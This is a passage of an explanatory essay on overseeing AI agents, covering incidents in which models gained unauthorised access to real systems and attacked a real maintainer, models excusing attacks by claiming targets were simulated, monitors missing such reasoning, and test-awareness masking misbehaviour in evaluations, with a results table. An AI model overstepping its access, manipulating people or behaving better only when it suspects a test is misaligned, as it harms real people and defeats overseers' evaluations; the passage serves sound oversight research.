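Reviewers can catch a failed attempt at manipulation by reading what the agent planned and sent. They can see a fake account in a single record, without surveying thousands of voters, but they have to read the record in time. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test happened between 25 and 28 July, and AISI discovered it only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. AISI has since begun introducing live monitoring of each evaluation.

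Searching many records is difficult even when reviewers know what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

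A manipulative letter has no marker as easy to check for as a web address. People could read all 10,000 of the bus-line agent's actions, but they would have to judge whether each letter informs its readers or frightens them.

The agent's own reasoning can mislead these reviewers. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated and gave poor reasons for thinking so. For example, it concluded that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported carrying on with the attack. The researchers interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because its reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

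Searching a model's reasoning for doubts would also miss many cases. Possible harm to real people or systems came up in only 11–57% of the transcripts with an attack, depending on the model. A reviewer of the bus-line agent would therefore have to check its stated reasons against the facts, for example by checking whether a deadline in a letter is real.

Reviewers may also see only a smaller model's summary of the reasoning. The Record reported that in AISI's incident, the smaller model appeared at one point to refuse to continue summarising because the plans involved deceiving people and taking over accounts, but it then resumed.

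An agent's finished work may not show that the way it works has changed. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) persuaded AI agents to change their position on a controversial topic, then gave them an unrelated task. Agents doing web research took 56% longer and visited 16.3% more sites than a baseline, though their final output could look normal. The main experiments used a small model, and the agents that were easiest to persuade didn't reliably change their work the most. If the effect also occurs in stronger models, the bus-line agent could change how residents' own AI agents search for news without the residents or a reviewer of their morning summaries noticing.

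Tracing such an effect requires complete records from every agent involved, and Jenkins and colleagues point out that another company may hold them. They also say that accountability conflicts with privacy. A full record of the bus-line campaign, for example, would include whatever residents had told the agent about their health, money and politics. Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving different reviewers access to different parts of a record, and deleting routine conversations sooner than evidence a regulator might need.

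### When the agent suspects a test

All these checks assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues examined this assumption by running models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recording how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also checked the models' reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were fabricated.

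| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

A model that suspects its targets are fictional may attack more readily than it would attack real people, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. The figure could be too low for a model that suspects an alignment test, since it may behave better than usual. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

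The same problem could make a useless penalty look effective. Suppose an agent sends frightening letters in 30% of the cases where they would help, but never when it suspects a test. If the unpenalised version suspects a test in 20% of trials and the penalised version in 90%, the assessor measures rates of 24% and 3%. The penalty seems to have removed seven-eighths of the behaviour, yet in a town where neither version suspected a test, both would still send the letters in 30% of those cases.

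An assessor can't solve this by discarding the trials in which the agent mentions a test. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have given it the idea, or the model may have already suspected a test without writing that down.

Under these conditions, bad results are more informative than good ones, because an agent that leaves simulated residents alone may have recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model said it was in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use. Mythos 5, for example, said it about an interaction with a real maintainer. If an agent manipulates the simulated residents, its developer therefore has a reason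 not to release it.

More realistic tests would reduce the suspicion, but they could also affect real people. The agents in AISI's exercise could reach a real maintainer because AISI had given them real internet access, which it now says evaluators must justify each time. A developer could let the bus-line agent work in a real town and have people approve every message before it goes out. That would protect the residents, but the trial would measure the combined influence of the agent and its reviewers, and the agent might behave differently once nobody was checking its messages.
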